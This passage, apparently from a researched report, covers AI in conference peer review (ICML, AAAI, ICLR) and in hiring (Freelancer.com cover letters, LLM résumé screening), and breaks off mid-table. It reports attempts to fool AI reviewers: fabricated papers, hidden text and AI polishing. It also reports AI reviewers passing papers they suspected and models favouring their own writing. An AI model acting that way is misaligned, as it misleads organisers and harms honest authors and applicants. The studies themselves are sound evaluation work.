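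The penalty is harder to defend than the test. ICML requires each paper to have one of its authors nominated as a reviewer, and it rejected the paper if that person broke the ban, even though the co-authors may have known nothing about the review. At the overall acceptance rate of 26.6%, about 130 of the 497 papers rejected this way would otherwise have been accepted. The punishment was also uneven, because 108 of the 506 reviewers were not nominated for any active submission, so their violations led to no rejections.

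In ICML's defence, these reviewers had agreed to the ban, and anyone who wanted AI help could have asked for Policy B. ICML had also warned that reviewers who failed in their duties might lose all their papers. Because reviewers are unpaid, their own papers are nearly the only thing a conference can take away. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* also allows the conference to give offenders' names to other conferences and journals that ask for them. *AI's latest casualty*, a commentary on the case, argues that AI lets reviewers hand over their judgement without being accountable for it, and that peer review breaks down when nobody can trace whose judgement it was.

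Enforcement also made work for people who had done nothing wrong. Area chairs had to replace deleted reviews, and some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews. *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, a personal account, adds that area chairs did not know which policy applied to which paper.

### The reviewers ICML missed

The chairs conceded that the marker was easy to get around and might catch only the most careless reviewers. Dudík and colleagues later surveyed ICML's reviewers anonymously. Of the 732 respondents who said they had worked under the ban, 22.5% admitted using a language model. The survey left out the people ICML had already caught. If the same rate held for everybody else under the ban, about 2,400 reviewers broke it unnoticed, nearly five times as many as ICML identified. This estimate is rough because people chose whether to answer.

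Most of those 2,400 probably did something milder than pasting in a whole review. Among all reviewers who used AI, the most common uses were polishing text (74%) and understanding the paper (67%), both of which Policy B allowed. But 36.5% of the 425 respondents who worked under Policy B admitted at least one forbidden use. About a quarter had used a model to think of feedback or questions, and 15% to identify strengths or weaknesses. Many blamed their workload or said they had not known what was allowed.

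ICML took no action on reviews that the marker flagged under Policy B, since the AI text might have come from polishing, which that policy allowed. Some respondents concluded that only a complete ban would work. Others thought that unenforceable rules only punish honest reviewers, and that conferences should hold people responsible for the quality of their reviews, however they write them. The ban did stop many reviewers from using AI. Among those who did not use it and explained why, 62% cited the rules.

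The choice of review policy may have made little difference to papers' results. ICML randomly moved 1,686 papers whose authors allowed AI to the stricter policy and compared them with 15,191 that stayed under the looser one. It accepted 27.0% of the papers under the stricter policy and 26.5% of those under the looser one, with average scores of 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews under the looser policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher, apparently in part because of their length.

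The rules in the trial changed behaviour only modestly. Pangram, the detector from the ICLR scan, classed 48% of reviews by people randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, against 35% for those randomly allowed AI. When both kinds of reviewer judged the same paper, the average difference between their scores was close to zero, with a margin of error of about 0.07 points. But if only the extra 13% of reviews with AI text could have caused a difference, even a half-point effect on each would have shifted the average by just 0.065 points, which is within that margin. The trial is therefore good evidence that ICML's choice of policy hardly affected decisions, but not that AI-written reviews give papers the same scores as human-written ones.

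### An official AI review for every AAAI paper

AAAI received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, twice as many as a year earlier, and recruited over 28,000 people to judge them. It also used OpenAI's GPT-5, a language model, to review all 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. Generating the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper, less than $23,000 in total, which OpenAI donated. If a review takes a person three hours, as Arbuzov and colleagues assumed for ICLR, one more human review of each paper would have taken about 69,000 hours.

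The system examined each paper in five stages:

- its story, meaning the problem it addresses and whether the evidence supports its main claim
- its presentation
- its evaluations, or experiments
- its correctness
- its significance compared with published work

The model could run code to check calculations and search the web for related papers. It then drafted a review, compared the draft with the paper, removed unsupported claims and wrote a final version. Another model screened the reviews for problems such as bias or revealing an author's identity, and people inspected whatever it flagged. The organisers checked 1,356 citations in 100 reviews for invented references. All the cited works existed, though one citation named the wrong venue.

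AAAI's AI reviews were clearly labeled, gave no score or recommendation, and replaced no human reviewer. Senior committee members could still read them when choosing which papers advanced to the second phase, so the reviews may have affected decisions. Nobody can tell how much, because every paper got an AI review, leaving no comparison group.

### What authors and reviewers thought of the AI reviews

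AAAI asked authors and committee members to rate both kinds of review on a five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and received 5,834 responses. AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. These were the largest advantages, and the three drawbacks:

| Statement about the review | AI reviews compared with human ones |
|---|---|
| Accurately identified technical errors | better by 0.67 |
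| Raised points the respondent had not considered | better by 0.61 |
| Suggested useful improvements to the presentation | better by 0.54 |
| Suggested useful improvements to the research design | better by 0.49 |
| Was thorough | better by 0.48 |
| Overemphasised minor issues | worse by 0.38 |
| Made technical errors itself | worse by 0.22 |
| Made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | worse by 0.11 |

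Overall, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Authors were more enthusiastic than committee members. About half the committee members said the AI review had missed something a person would probably have caught, and nearly as many said it had found something a person would have struggled to catch. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

The respondents were a small, self-selected part of the conference, and the team that built the system also ran the survey. Respondents still criticised the reviews in written comments, most often for judging novelty, significance and impact poorly. Others said the reviews were so long that they added to the work of authors and reviewers.

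Biswas and colleagues found the same weakness in a separate test, in which a model planted 783 flaws in papers from the previous year's conference and the system tried to find them. The system found 76% of the flaws in correctness and 75% of those in the experiments, but only 45% of those in significance. A model given a single instruction to review the paper, which is closer to how a hurried reviewer would use a chatbot, found 43% of all the flaws, compared with 64% for the full system. The test did not count false alarms, so a system could have scored well by flagging everything.

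### AI feedback for human reviewers

A year earlier, ICLR had tried a more cautious use of AI, in which a model commented on the reviews but did not review the papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) reports the trial, which randomly divided the papers into three equal groups where all, half or none of the reviews were to receive feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, five cooperating instances of Claude Sonnet 3.5 checked it for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the comments, and the reviewer could ignore them. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to a table with those results, and the reviewer asked about a newer version of Llama instead.

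The trial covered 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers, and 18,946 of the reviews received feedback, at a cost of about 50 cents each. Reviewers changed 26.6% of these, compared with 9.4% of the reviews in the control group. The comparison is slightly unequal because most of the other reviews selected for feedback got none after the system judged that they didn't need it. But even if reviewers changed none of the selected reviews that got no feedback, the share for the whole selected group would still be 22%.

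Reviewers adopted about 12,200 suggestions, or 18% of those they received. Those who revised after getting feedback added 80 words on average. Two researchers, who did not know which version was which, preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs. However, the pairs came only from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so this result is weak evidence about the average review. Authors' replies were 6% longer when their reviewer had been selected for feedback.

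Scores and decisions hardly changed. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for AI feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be chance. That is a good result for an organiser who wants clearer reviews without letting AI influence acceptance. The feedback doesn't help a conference that is short of reviewers, because someone still has to write each review first.

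### AI reviewers and fabricated papers

None of these trials tested what would happen if an AI reviewer's verdict counted and an author tried to deceive it. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *BadScientist*. They had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers about experiments that nobody had run, then had three OpenAI models review the papers. They used 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025 to set a pass mark that would accept about 32% of papers, the conference's own acceptance rate.

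The AI reviewers accepted 67% of the fabricated papers that reported extraordinary improvements over earlier methods, or 82% with a slightly lower pass mark. They accepted other kinds of fabricated papers less often. For example, they accepted 32% of the papers that compared their method only with convenient rivals, about the same rate as for real submissions.

The reviewers often gave passing scores to papers they found suspicious. At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern about 40% of the papers with extraordinary results. The most suspicious model, o3, still gave a passing score to between 26% and 52% of the papers it had doubts about, depending on the kind of fabrication. When told to check for fabrication while reviewing a mixture of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the models raised concerns about 86% instead of 57%, but they also accepted 44% instead of 28%.

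When used as a fraud detector, the best arrangement caught 82% of the fabricated papers and wrongly flagged 45% of the real ones. If 2% of 20,000 submissions were fabricated, it would catch about 330 of the 400 fakes and flag about 8,800 honest papers, so organisers would have to investigate about 27 honest papers for each fake it caught.

These models date from 2025, and they read each paper once, without running code or searching the literature. Today's models are much stronger, and AAAI's system could already run code and search the literature. Jiang and colleagues also didn't compare the models with human reviewers, who might have accepted many of the same papers. But even a better reviewer, human or AI, would need the data or the code to detect invented numbers that are consistent with each other.

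### Do AI reviewers favour AI prose?

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann and colleagues gave a language model 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, each with an AI review, and had it rewrite them without new experiments. The rewrites raised the average score from AI reviewers by 0.45 on a ten-point scale and cost about 25 cents a paper. Most of the edits changed the style, adding cautious words such as "may" and emphatic ones such as "robust", but some added interpretations that the results did not support.

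Some of the 0.45 gain may be deserved, because a few edits may have answered a fair criticism. Baumann and colleagues reply that nobody checked the rewritten papers. The rewriting also made the papers more alike. Most conferences forbid the hidden text that some authors have used to try to sway AI reviewers, but openly having AI polish a paper breaks no rule.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated research and peer review with an AI researcher and AI reviewers. The AI researcher predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them. The AI reviewers still gave AI-written papers higher scores than human-written ones, while human judges more often preferred the human-written ones.

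That could mean that AI reviewers favour AI prose, or only that they are lenient with weak papers. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI reviewers inflated the ratings of weak papers and were less sensitive to quality. Since ICLR 2026 papers with more AI text got lower scores on average, a reviewer who was generous to all weak papers would seem to favour AI-written ones. The rewriting experiment avoids this problem by comparing two versions of the same paper. It shows that AI editing raises scores, but not whether a preference for AI prose is the cause.

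### How far AI reviewers agree

AI reviews at ICLR tended to repeat each other's criticisms, and a panel misses more flaws when its reviewers overlook the same ones. If each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of missing a flaw, all three will miss it 12.5% of the time when their errors are independent, but 50% of the time when they always err together.

Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with human scores. The AI reviewers also scored the 60 papers higher than people did, averaging 7.3 (GPT) and 6.1 (Claude) against 4.3. Their comments were repetitive. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, whereas the most common phrases in the real ICLR reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. In real ICLR reviews, the difference in similarity between fully AI-generated reviews and the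 rest was statistically clear but much smaller than in the simulation.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) draws on 45 scientists' assessments of reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two criticisms from different AI models were similar 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two from different human reviewers. Two criticisms from the same model's review were similar less often (13.5%) than two from different models. One explanation is that a model spreads its comments across a paper, while several models independently pick out the same main concerns.

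Other evidence points the opposite way. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics papers and compared which ones various AI systems caught. The errors the systems caught overlapped only partly. Two of the best systems did best on citation and numerical errors. Which of these errors one system caught was almost independent of which the other caught, so using both would catch considerably more than using either alone.

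These findings are compatible because AI models tend to raise the same broad complaints when asked for an opinion, while the specific mistakes they find depend on how each system searches and what tools it has. A conference could therefore gain from running several different error checkers, but three AI opinions on whether a paper matters give it much less information than three independent ones.

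### The case for official AI reviews

Human review is a weak standard for judging AI reviews. Dudík and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw. In another experiment, at NeurIPS in 2021, about half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from other reviewers. AAAI's respondents thought AI reviews were best at catching technical errors, and at less than a dollar per review, a conference can check every paper for them.

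ICML's experience also suggests that reviewers will use AI whatever the rules are. An official AI review is at least labeled and produced the same way for every paper. Under AAAI's arrangement with OpenAI, the company kept no copy of the papers, whereas ICML admitted that it could not realistically check which tools its reviewers gave papers to. The results on planted flaws suggest that a purpose-built system is also more thorough than a chatbot given a single instruction. Several respondents to the ICML survey wanted conferences to give reviewers an approved model and log its use.

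Support for official AI reviews may be growing. Baumann and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support them. In July 2026, 54% of ICML respondents supported a pilot of labelled AI reviews alongside human ones, although the survey questions differed. Only 22% of the ICML respondents wanted such a review for every paper, while 32% preferred to let authors opt in, and 30% opposed any fully automated reviews.

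### The case against

Baumann and colleagues argue that human reviewers make different mistakes from one another, some of which cancel out, and a trick that fools one reviewer rarely fools the next. A single AI system has the same blind spots for all 22,977 papers, so a trick that works on one paper may work on the rest.

AAAI withheld its exact instructions to the model so that authors could not tailor papers to them. This offers some protection, but it conflicts with what Baumann and colleagues want, which is for conferences to publish those instructions so that outsiders can look for bias.

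AI reviews are also weakest where gatekeepers most need help. The flood includes many papers that are, in Bichler and Gopal's terms, correct but marginal, and AAAI's system was much better at spotting errors than at judging significance. The pilot didn't reduce anyone's workload either, because it replaced no reviewers and gave authors, reviewers and area chairs another long document to read. Conferences would save work only if they used fewer people, and the evidence on fabricated papers and inflated scores weighs most heavily against doing that.

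Better models will weaken some of these objections, but Baumann and colleagues argue that the possibility of a better system later does not justify a conference deploying one that fails now. They also argue that accuracy would not settle who is accountable for a wrong decision. They accept AI for tasks whose results people can quickly check, such as finding invented references.

AAAI's decision to leave scores and recommendations out of its AI reviews answers much of this criticism, because authors had no score to inflate. The remaining risk is that people defer to the AI's comments. Few committee members thought they had done so, but they may have been influenced without realizing it.

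NeurIPS and the language-processing conference EMNLP set up experiments for 2026. NeurIPS randomly assigned volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with unrestricted AI help or with a structured assistant, and asked area chairs to rate the reviews without knowing which group they came from. EMNLP showed AI reviews only to authors, after the rebuttals, and asked how accurate they were. Neither experiment tests whether official AI reviews lead to better decisions, because that would require providing them for some papers and not others.

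## Freelancer.com: cover letters before and after AI writing tools

Employers rarely publish how many applications they receive, so most figures on hiring come from companies that run job sites or sell recruiting software. LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, said in September 2026 that job seekers were sending 30% more applications than before the pandemic (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*). In January, HR Dive reported LinkedIn's finding that US applicants per open role had doubled since spring 2022. *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, 2026) cites the recruiting company Ashby, which counted roughly 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021.

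These figures measure different things. The total number of applications on LinkedIn rose by 45% in the year to mid-2025. *Job Seekers* (Jackson, 2025) puts the total at 11,000 a minute, while *Recruiters are 'drinking through a fire hose' of job applications, experts say* (Caldwell, 2025) gives nearly 9,500, from a LinkedIn representative, and the same 45% growth. If the total grew that much in one year, Shapero's figure of 30% growth since before the pandemic probably refers to applications per person.

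### AI, one-click applying and a weak job market

Applicants per job can rise even if nobody sends more applications. If a third of openings disappear and the same applications go to the rest, each remaining job gets 50% more. US employers had 7.08 million openings in August 2026, a five-month low, and apart from the pandemic they were hiring at close to the slowest rate in ten years (Burleigh's figures). People who are turned down also apply again, which adds to the total. Ashby's comparison starts almost two years before ChatGPT, and a hiring slowdown alone would raise its ratio. City AM's *UK job applicants double amid AI-driven squeeze* attributes the increase to a slowing economy and competition for jobs as well as AI.

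One-click applying is also older than ChatGPT. A spokesman for the job site Indeed told Walker that chatbots and easy-apply buttons together create a "huge volume of noise". LinkedIn combined the two in June 2026 with an assistant for paying users that fills in applications and adds cover letters, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *LinkedIn automates job application process for premium users*.

Freelancer.com is a website where employers hire freelancers for small tasks. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses the site's internal records for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. The average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and 63 afterwards. Employers posted about 1,440 of these jobs a month before the release and 1,380 after it, so the drop in postings explains little of the increase.

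How much AI contributed to the increase in applications is still uncertain. Freelancer.com's own AI writing tool produced 14% of the later applications, and without them each job would still have drawn about 54 applications. Some of the other applicants surely used ChatGPT, which the site's records can't show, but many were new. The share of applications from people who had never won a job on the site rose from 13% to 21%.

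Judging by their clicks, employers considered only some of the applications for each job, about 12 before ChatGPT and 17 after it. A cover letter therefore mattered only if the site ranked the applicant high enough to be considered, and that ranking depends mostly on reputation.

### How Galdin and Silbert measured tailoring

Freelancers on the site apply for a job with a price and a short proposal that serves as a cover letter. To measure how closely each letter addressed the job, Galdin and Silbert had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, score it from 0 to 2 on each of nine questions. Five concern tailoring, such as whether the writer has read the details of the post and understands how complex the task is. The other four concern general quality: relevant skills, evidence of experience, clear English and a professional tone.

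The score is

s = (18/28) × (2 × tailoring points + general points),

which runs from 0 to 18. The tailoring points drop to zero if the letter is more than 96% identical to another one by the same person, because a pasted letter takes no effort for the particular job. In a small check, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

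Employers' choices then reveal what a better letter was worth. Galdin and Silbert estimated how much the chance of being hired rose with the letter's score and how much it fell with the price, holding reputation, country and speed of reply constant. Dividing one effect by the other gives a value in dollars:

| | Before ChatGPT | After late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
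| Value of a letter one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of a reputation one standard deviation better | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Extra chance of a five-star job per point of letter score | 1.7 percentage points | none |

Before ChatGPT, a freelancer with a better letter was as likely to be hired as one with a weaker letter who bid $25.67 less, on jobs where the average bid was about $150. Employers valued the tailoring, but the value they put on the four general qualities was too small to distinguish from zero.

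### A minute and a half of effort

The letters were informative because they took a little effort. Galdin and Silbert measured the time between a freelancer opening a job post and applying, which averaged 88 seconds before ChatGPT. When the same freelancer took longer, the letter was usually more tailored. Freelancers who took longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

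Letters written with the site's AI tool scored 11.9 on average, a level few people had reached unaided. Those that took more time tended to score lower, perhaps because editing removed some of the detail that the scoring rewarded. Time spent still predicted a good result almost as well as before, but employers, who see only the letter, could no longer tell from it who had taken the time.

A language model may score text written by another language model too generously. That could inflate the later scores, but it would not explain why employers stopped rewarding high ones. The evidence on finished jobs is limited to people who were hired. It comes from about 8,200 jobs before ChatGPT and 1,700 after, though even the smaller sample is easily large enough to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one.

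### Recovering ability from bids and effort

These comparisons can't separate the effect of losing the signal in cover letters from everything else that changed after 2022, including the work itself. Galdin and Silbert therefore modeled the pre-ChatGPT market to estimate what would happen if letters stopped informing employers and nothing else changed.

In the model, each freelancer knows two things that the employer doesn't: c, the lowest payment that would make the job worthwhile, and A, a measure of ability. The freelancer chooses a bid b and an effort e to maximise

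P(b, e) × (b − c) − e²/(2A),

where P is the chance of being hired. The last term is the cost of writing, which falls as ability rises. This is Spence's condition for an informative signal. Effort produces a letter score, with some luck added. The employer sees the score, the bid and the freelancer's record, works out how able the writers of such letters usually are, and hires the applicant who offers the most for the price, or nobody.

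The researchers observe b and e for most applications and can estimate P from the records, so they can infer c and A. Suppose someone bids $150 with a 2% chance of being hired, and each extra dollar would cut that chance by 0.02 percentage points. That bid is the best choice only if the freelancer would make a profit of $100 (2 divided by 0.02) if hired, so c must be $50. Now suppose another minute of writing would raise the chance by 0.4 points, which is worth 40 cents (0.4% of $100). A freelancer whose cost of writing for another minute reaches 40 cents after two minutes has four times the A of one whose cost reaches 40 cents after half a minute.

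By this method, employers valued a freelancer at the 80th percentile of ability at about $97 more than one at the 20th. Country, reputation and speed of reply explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, so without letters an employer would know little about how able an applicant was. The correlation between letter score and ability was 0.55. More able freelancers also tended to want more money, but the correlation was only 0.19.

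"Ability" in the model means whatever makes it easier to put effort into a letter. It could include enthusiasm for the job, and the 0.55 partly follows from inferring ability from effort. The model's estimates also imply that more than a quarter of freelancers would pay to be hired. Galdin and Silbert attribute this to the value of a first good review, which the model leaves out, along with anything else that happens after the job.

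### Who is hired when letters stop informing

In the simulation, writing costs nothing, everyone can send a perfect letter, and employers ignore letters altogether. Freelancers compete on price and on their visible record. Those in the top fifth for ability are hired 19% less often than before, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The effect also depends on how much they need to be paid:

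| Change in the chance of being hired | Lowest fifth for cost | Highest fifth for cost |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth for ability | −14.9% | −24.1% |
| Bottom fifth for ability | +13.8% | +38.6% |

Able freelancers who can't afford to work cheaply lose the most, because their cover letters justified their prices. The 38.6% gain for weak, expensive freelancers is large only in relative terms, since employers seldom hired them before and still seldom would.

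Employers hire less able workers but pay them about 5% less, and their overall benefit rises by less than 1%. Workers' overall benefit falls by 4%, even after counting the time they save on writing, and the combined benefit falls by 1%. Losing the signal from cover letters mainly moves jobs and income from one group of workers to another. This result depends on abler workers charging more, because if the ablest had also been the cheapest, employers would have chosen them on price anyway.

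The simulation models a larger change than the market had seen by 2024, when a better letter still had 58% of its old dollar value. Actual winning bids fell by 4.6% after ChatGPT's release, close to the simulated 5%, but this only weakly supports the model because all bids fell by about as much.

### Freelancer.com's AI Bid Writer

Freelancer.com launched its AI Bid Writer on April 19, 2023, without announcing it beforehand. The tool writes a cover letter in one click, based on the job post and the freelancer's profile. Only freelancers on the more expensive membership plans could use it, so Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) used the others as a comparison group in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. They studied 5.8 million applications to web-programming and internet-marketing jobs over eight months in 2023.

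Their measure of tailoring is simpler than Galdin and Silbert's. It compares the words in the letter with those in the job post and gives more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. Mentioning the particular software the employer uses raises a letter's score, while a generic phrase like "I am hard-working" adds nothing. Because no language model grades the letters, there is no risk of an AI grader favouring AI-written ones.

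About 65% of the freelancers with access tried the tool, and it wrote 17% of all cover letters. Using it raised how closely letters were tailored to the job post by 1.3 standard deviations. The weakest writers gained most from access, which narrowed the differences between letters that employers had relied on. Freelancers sent more than three quarters of the AI letters within a minute of clicking to generate them.

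Employers adjusted in the first month. The link between tailoring a cover letter and getting a callback (a private message from the employer) weakened by 52%, and its link with job offers disappeared. Employers who had hired on the site before cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, while other employers cut it by just over a quarter. The link between reputation and callbacks strengthened by 22%.

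The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters the tool had written and by 36% for letters from people who didn't use it. Some of those people may have used ChatGPT instead. But those who still wrote careful letters by hand got about a third less benefit from tailoring them, because employers couldn't tell their letters from the others.

Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs were filled or completed, or in bids and pay. Galdin and Silbert's simulation also shows little change in jobs filled, with the share falling only from 40.9% to 40.2%. The simulation's 5% fall in pay should have been easier to detect, but the simulation removes the signal completely, while the tool only weakened it. The number of jobs filled and average pay also wouldn't show whether the jobs had gone to different people.

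The number of applications didn't jump after the launch either. Unlike ordinary job sites, Freelancer.com limits people to 6 applications a month on free plans and 100 on the cheapest plan that includes the tool. Cui and colleagues suggest that these limits held the volume down.

Access to the tool may have raised applicants' chance of a callback by about 5%, but the estimate is fragile. It depends on the assumption that GPT-4, a more capable model that OpenAI released a month earlier, had already had its full effect. It also fails if callback rates for applicants with and without access would have diverged even modestly without the tool. Among AI letters, about three extra minutes of editing was associated with a 0.29-percentage-point higher chance of an offer, from a base of 0.44%. People probably edit more when a job suits them, so the editing itself may explain little of the difference.

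### A spelling and grammar checker that helped applicants

An experiment from before ChatGPT seems to contradict this. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) studied 480,948 people who signed up to a large online labour market in June and July 2021. A random half could see suggestions from a spelling, grammar and style checker while writing their profiles, which serve as résumés on the site.

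In their first month, people with the checker were 8% more likely to be hired, with a margin of error from 3% to 13%. They didn't apply for more jobs or ask for more money. Employers seemed equally satisfied with both groups, giving each an average private rating of 8.84 out of 10. If good writing had been a signal of ability, the checker would have misled employers into hiring weaker people, and its users should have received lower ratings.

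Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that good writing mainly helps employers understand what an applicant can do, which they call the "clarity view" as opposed to the "signaling view". The ratings are a weak test of this view because, with an 8% increase in hires, only about one hire in 14 in the assisted group was an extra one. If those extra hires had scored one point lower than everyone else, the group's average would have fallen by 0.07, which is within the comparison's statistical noise. The ratings can rule out extra hires who were about two points worse, but not ones who were slightly worse.

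### Do the findings conflict?

The studies may have reached different results because they were done at different stages of AI adoption. The checker reached half of the newcomers on one site for five weeks, and employers had no reason to discount clean prose. The AI Bid Writer and ChatGPT reached a whole market at once. Early users would gain an advantage until employers learned to discount clean prose. The fragile 5% gain in callbacks fits this explanation because it was largest in the first two months.

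But timing can't be the whole explanation, because the experiment took place in the middle of Galdin and Silbert's earlier period. That same summer, employers on Freelancer.com were paying for tailoring and giving no measurable weight to clear English. The two studies looked at different kinds of writing. A profile is written once and used for every application, so it doesn't show interest in a particular job, and a checker corrects its sentences without changing the facts.

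The difference matters most for weak applicants. In van Inwegen and colleagues' model, an able worker can, with some effort, write a résumé that proves their ability, but a weak worker can't, however hard they try. Suppose half the applicants are able and worth 2 to an employer, the rest are worth 1, and employers pay what they expect to get. If half the able applicants write good résumés, they earn 2 and everybody else earns 1.33. If a checker raises that share to 80%, more able applicants earn 2, but everybody else's pay falls to 1.17. Easier writing therefore makes hiring more accurate but lowers weak applicants' pay.

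If a language model can write a convincing résumé for weak applicants too, employers can't tell applicants apart and pay everybody 1.5. Weak applicants gain, and the able ones who used to stand out lose. Both results follow from easier writing, and they differ in whether the tool can supply the evidence as well as the wording. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) also shows in theory that giving applicants AI can either increase or reduce an evaluator's mistakes. Van Inwegen and colleagues expected more capable tools to "ruin" writing as a signal, if it had ever been one.

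*Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants. The better letters did not lead to more interviews, because the improvement came in standard passages that recruiters cared little about. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI put more value on good letters written by people. This helps good writers only if recruiters can tell that they wrote their letters themselves.

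### Newcomers without a record

Employers on Freelancer.com could still judge workers by the past jobs and reviews shown on the site, which favours people who already have them. Galdin and Silbert estimate that before ChatGPT, employers valued a freelancer with a high reputation about $87 more than a newcomer, other things being equal. A newcomer could close $26 of that gap with a cover letter one standard deviation better. By 2024 the same improvement was worth $15, and employers gave reputation more weight.

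Most employers have no such reviews to consult. Cui and colleagues expect the loss to be worse for first-time job seekers and college applicants, who have few other ways to show what they can do. Galdin and Silbert are more hopeful about markets with less competition, where AI could help people explain what kind of work they want. On Freelancer.com, each small coding job draws 60 applicants, so they all have a reason to say it is the job they want.

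## Employers' AI: résumé screening and automated interviews

Most employers have no star ratings to use when cover letters are no longer very informative, and software now does much of the initial sorting. More than 80% of US employers, and virtually all of the Fortune 500, use AI tools in hiring, according to unnamed surveys cited by Reuters in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). "AI tools" could mean anything from a program that books interviews to one that ranks applicants.

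Ranking by AI may be much less common than that. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and job seekers are suing the company over three AI features that employers can choose to enable. The plaintiffs' statements describe applications to about 600 employers, of which 112 (roughly 18%) had enabled at least one of the features. These are Workday's own numbers, from a court filing summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company benefits from a low figure, and some of the other employers may have used another firm's tools.

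### From keyword filters to language models

A keyword filter looks for words the employer has chosen, such as a qualification or a programming language, and drops or demotes résumés without them. It misses people who describe the same skill in other words, and anyone can beat it by copying phrases from the job advertisement. Matching tools instead score how closely a résumé fits the job. Two of the disputed Workday features do this, and the third searches past applicants for people who might suit a new opening.

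PSG Global Solutions, which recruits call-centre staff for large firms, gives each online applicant a simple "engagement score" based on how much detail they put in the form, and drops those below a threshold. This made sense when filling in a form took patience, but a chatbot can now supply as much detail as an applicant wants.

A language model can read the whole résumé, connect its parts and judge it without a list of keywords. That should help applicants who wrote "ran projects" but never "project management". The applicant may also have used the same kind of program to write the résumé.

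### Models that prefer their own summaries

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether a language model favors résumé summaries it wrote itself. They started with 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before language models were common. They removed each résumé's opening summary, usually about 50 words long, and had a model write a new one from the rest. The same model then compared the two summaries, without seeing the rest of the résumé, and picked the stronger. Both summaries described the same person, so a judge with no preference for either one's writing would choose each about half the time.

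Xu and colleagues measure the bias as the difference between two probabilities:

P(model picks its own summary) − P(model picks the human one).

The two rates add up to 1, so a bias of 82% means that the model picked its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time. Eight of the nine models favoured their own writing, with biases of 26% to 98%.

Some of those summaries may have been better, so Xu and colleagues adjusted for length, tone, grammar and how closely each summary matched the rest of the résumé. The bias of the five larger models still ranged from 67% to 82%, with GPT-4o the highest. The researchers also hired 18 people to compare samples of the summaries. The three models in this check tended to pick their own summary even when the judges preferred the applicant's, though each comparison had only three judges.

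The models favored machine writing over human writing much more than they favored any particular model's work. DeepSeek-V3 picked its own summaries over GPT-4o's about 56% of the time after the same adjustments, while GPT-4o leaned towards DeepSeek's. An applicant therefore gains a good deal by using a language model, but little by guessing which one the employer uses. The bias also appeared, though it was usually weaker, when the models only polished the applicant's own summary.

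### How much it changes a shortlist

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool had two résumés for each of five candidates, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary written by the model. The model then chose four of the ten résumés. Those with its own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be chosen, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting and narrowest in fields such as agriculture.

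Real pools don't contain each candidate twice, and the effect on an individual depends on what everyone else does. Suppose an employer shortlists 10% of applicants and those who use AI are 60% more likely to get through:

| Share of applicants using AI | Chance of being shortlisted with AI | Chance without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.1% | 9.4% |
| 50% | 12.3% | 7.7% |
| 90% | 10.4% | 6.5% |

The first candidates to use AI gain a lot and hardly reduce anyone else's chances. Once nearly everyone uses it, users gain almost nothing, but the few who still write their own applications have lost about a third of their chances. Employers never gain, because the candidates' qualifications don't change.

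The models tested date from around 2024, and current ones are far stronger, so the effect sizes may have changed. Xu and colleagues argue that the problem comes from using similar systems to write and to judge, whatever the version. AI reviewers also give higher scores to AI-polished conference papers, which is consistent with this argument. Human recruiters seem harder to impress, since better AI-assisted cover letters did not win more interviews in the field experiments.

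### Two remedies

Xu and colleagues tried telling the model not to consider whether a person or an AI had written the text. They also tried a majority vote between the large model and two very small ones, which had little or no preference for their own writing. Converted from their measure of bias, these are the shares of cases in which the model or panel chose the large model's summary over the human one:

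| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
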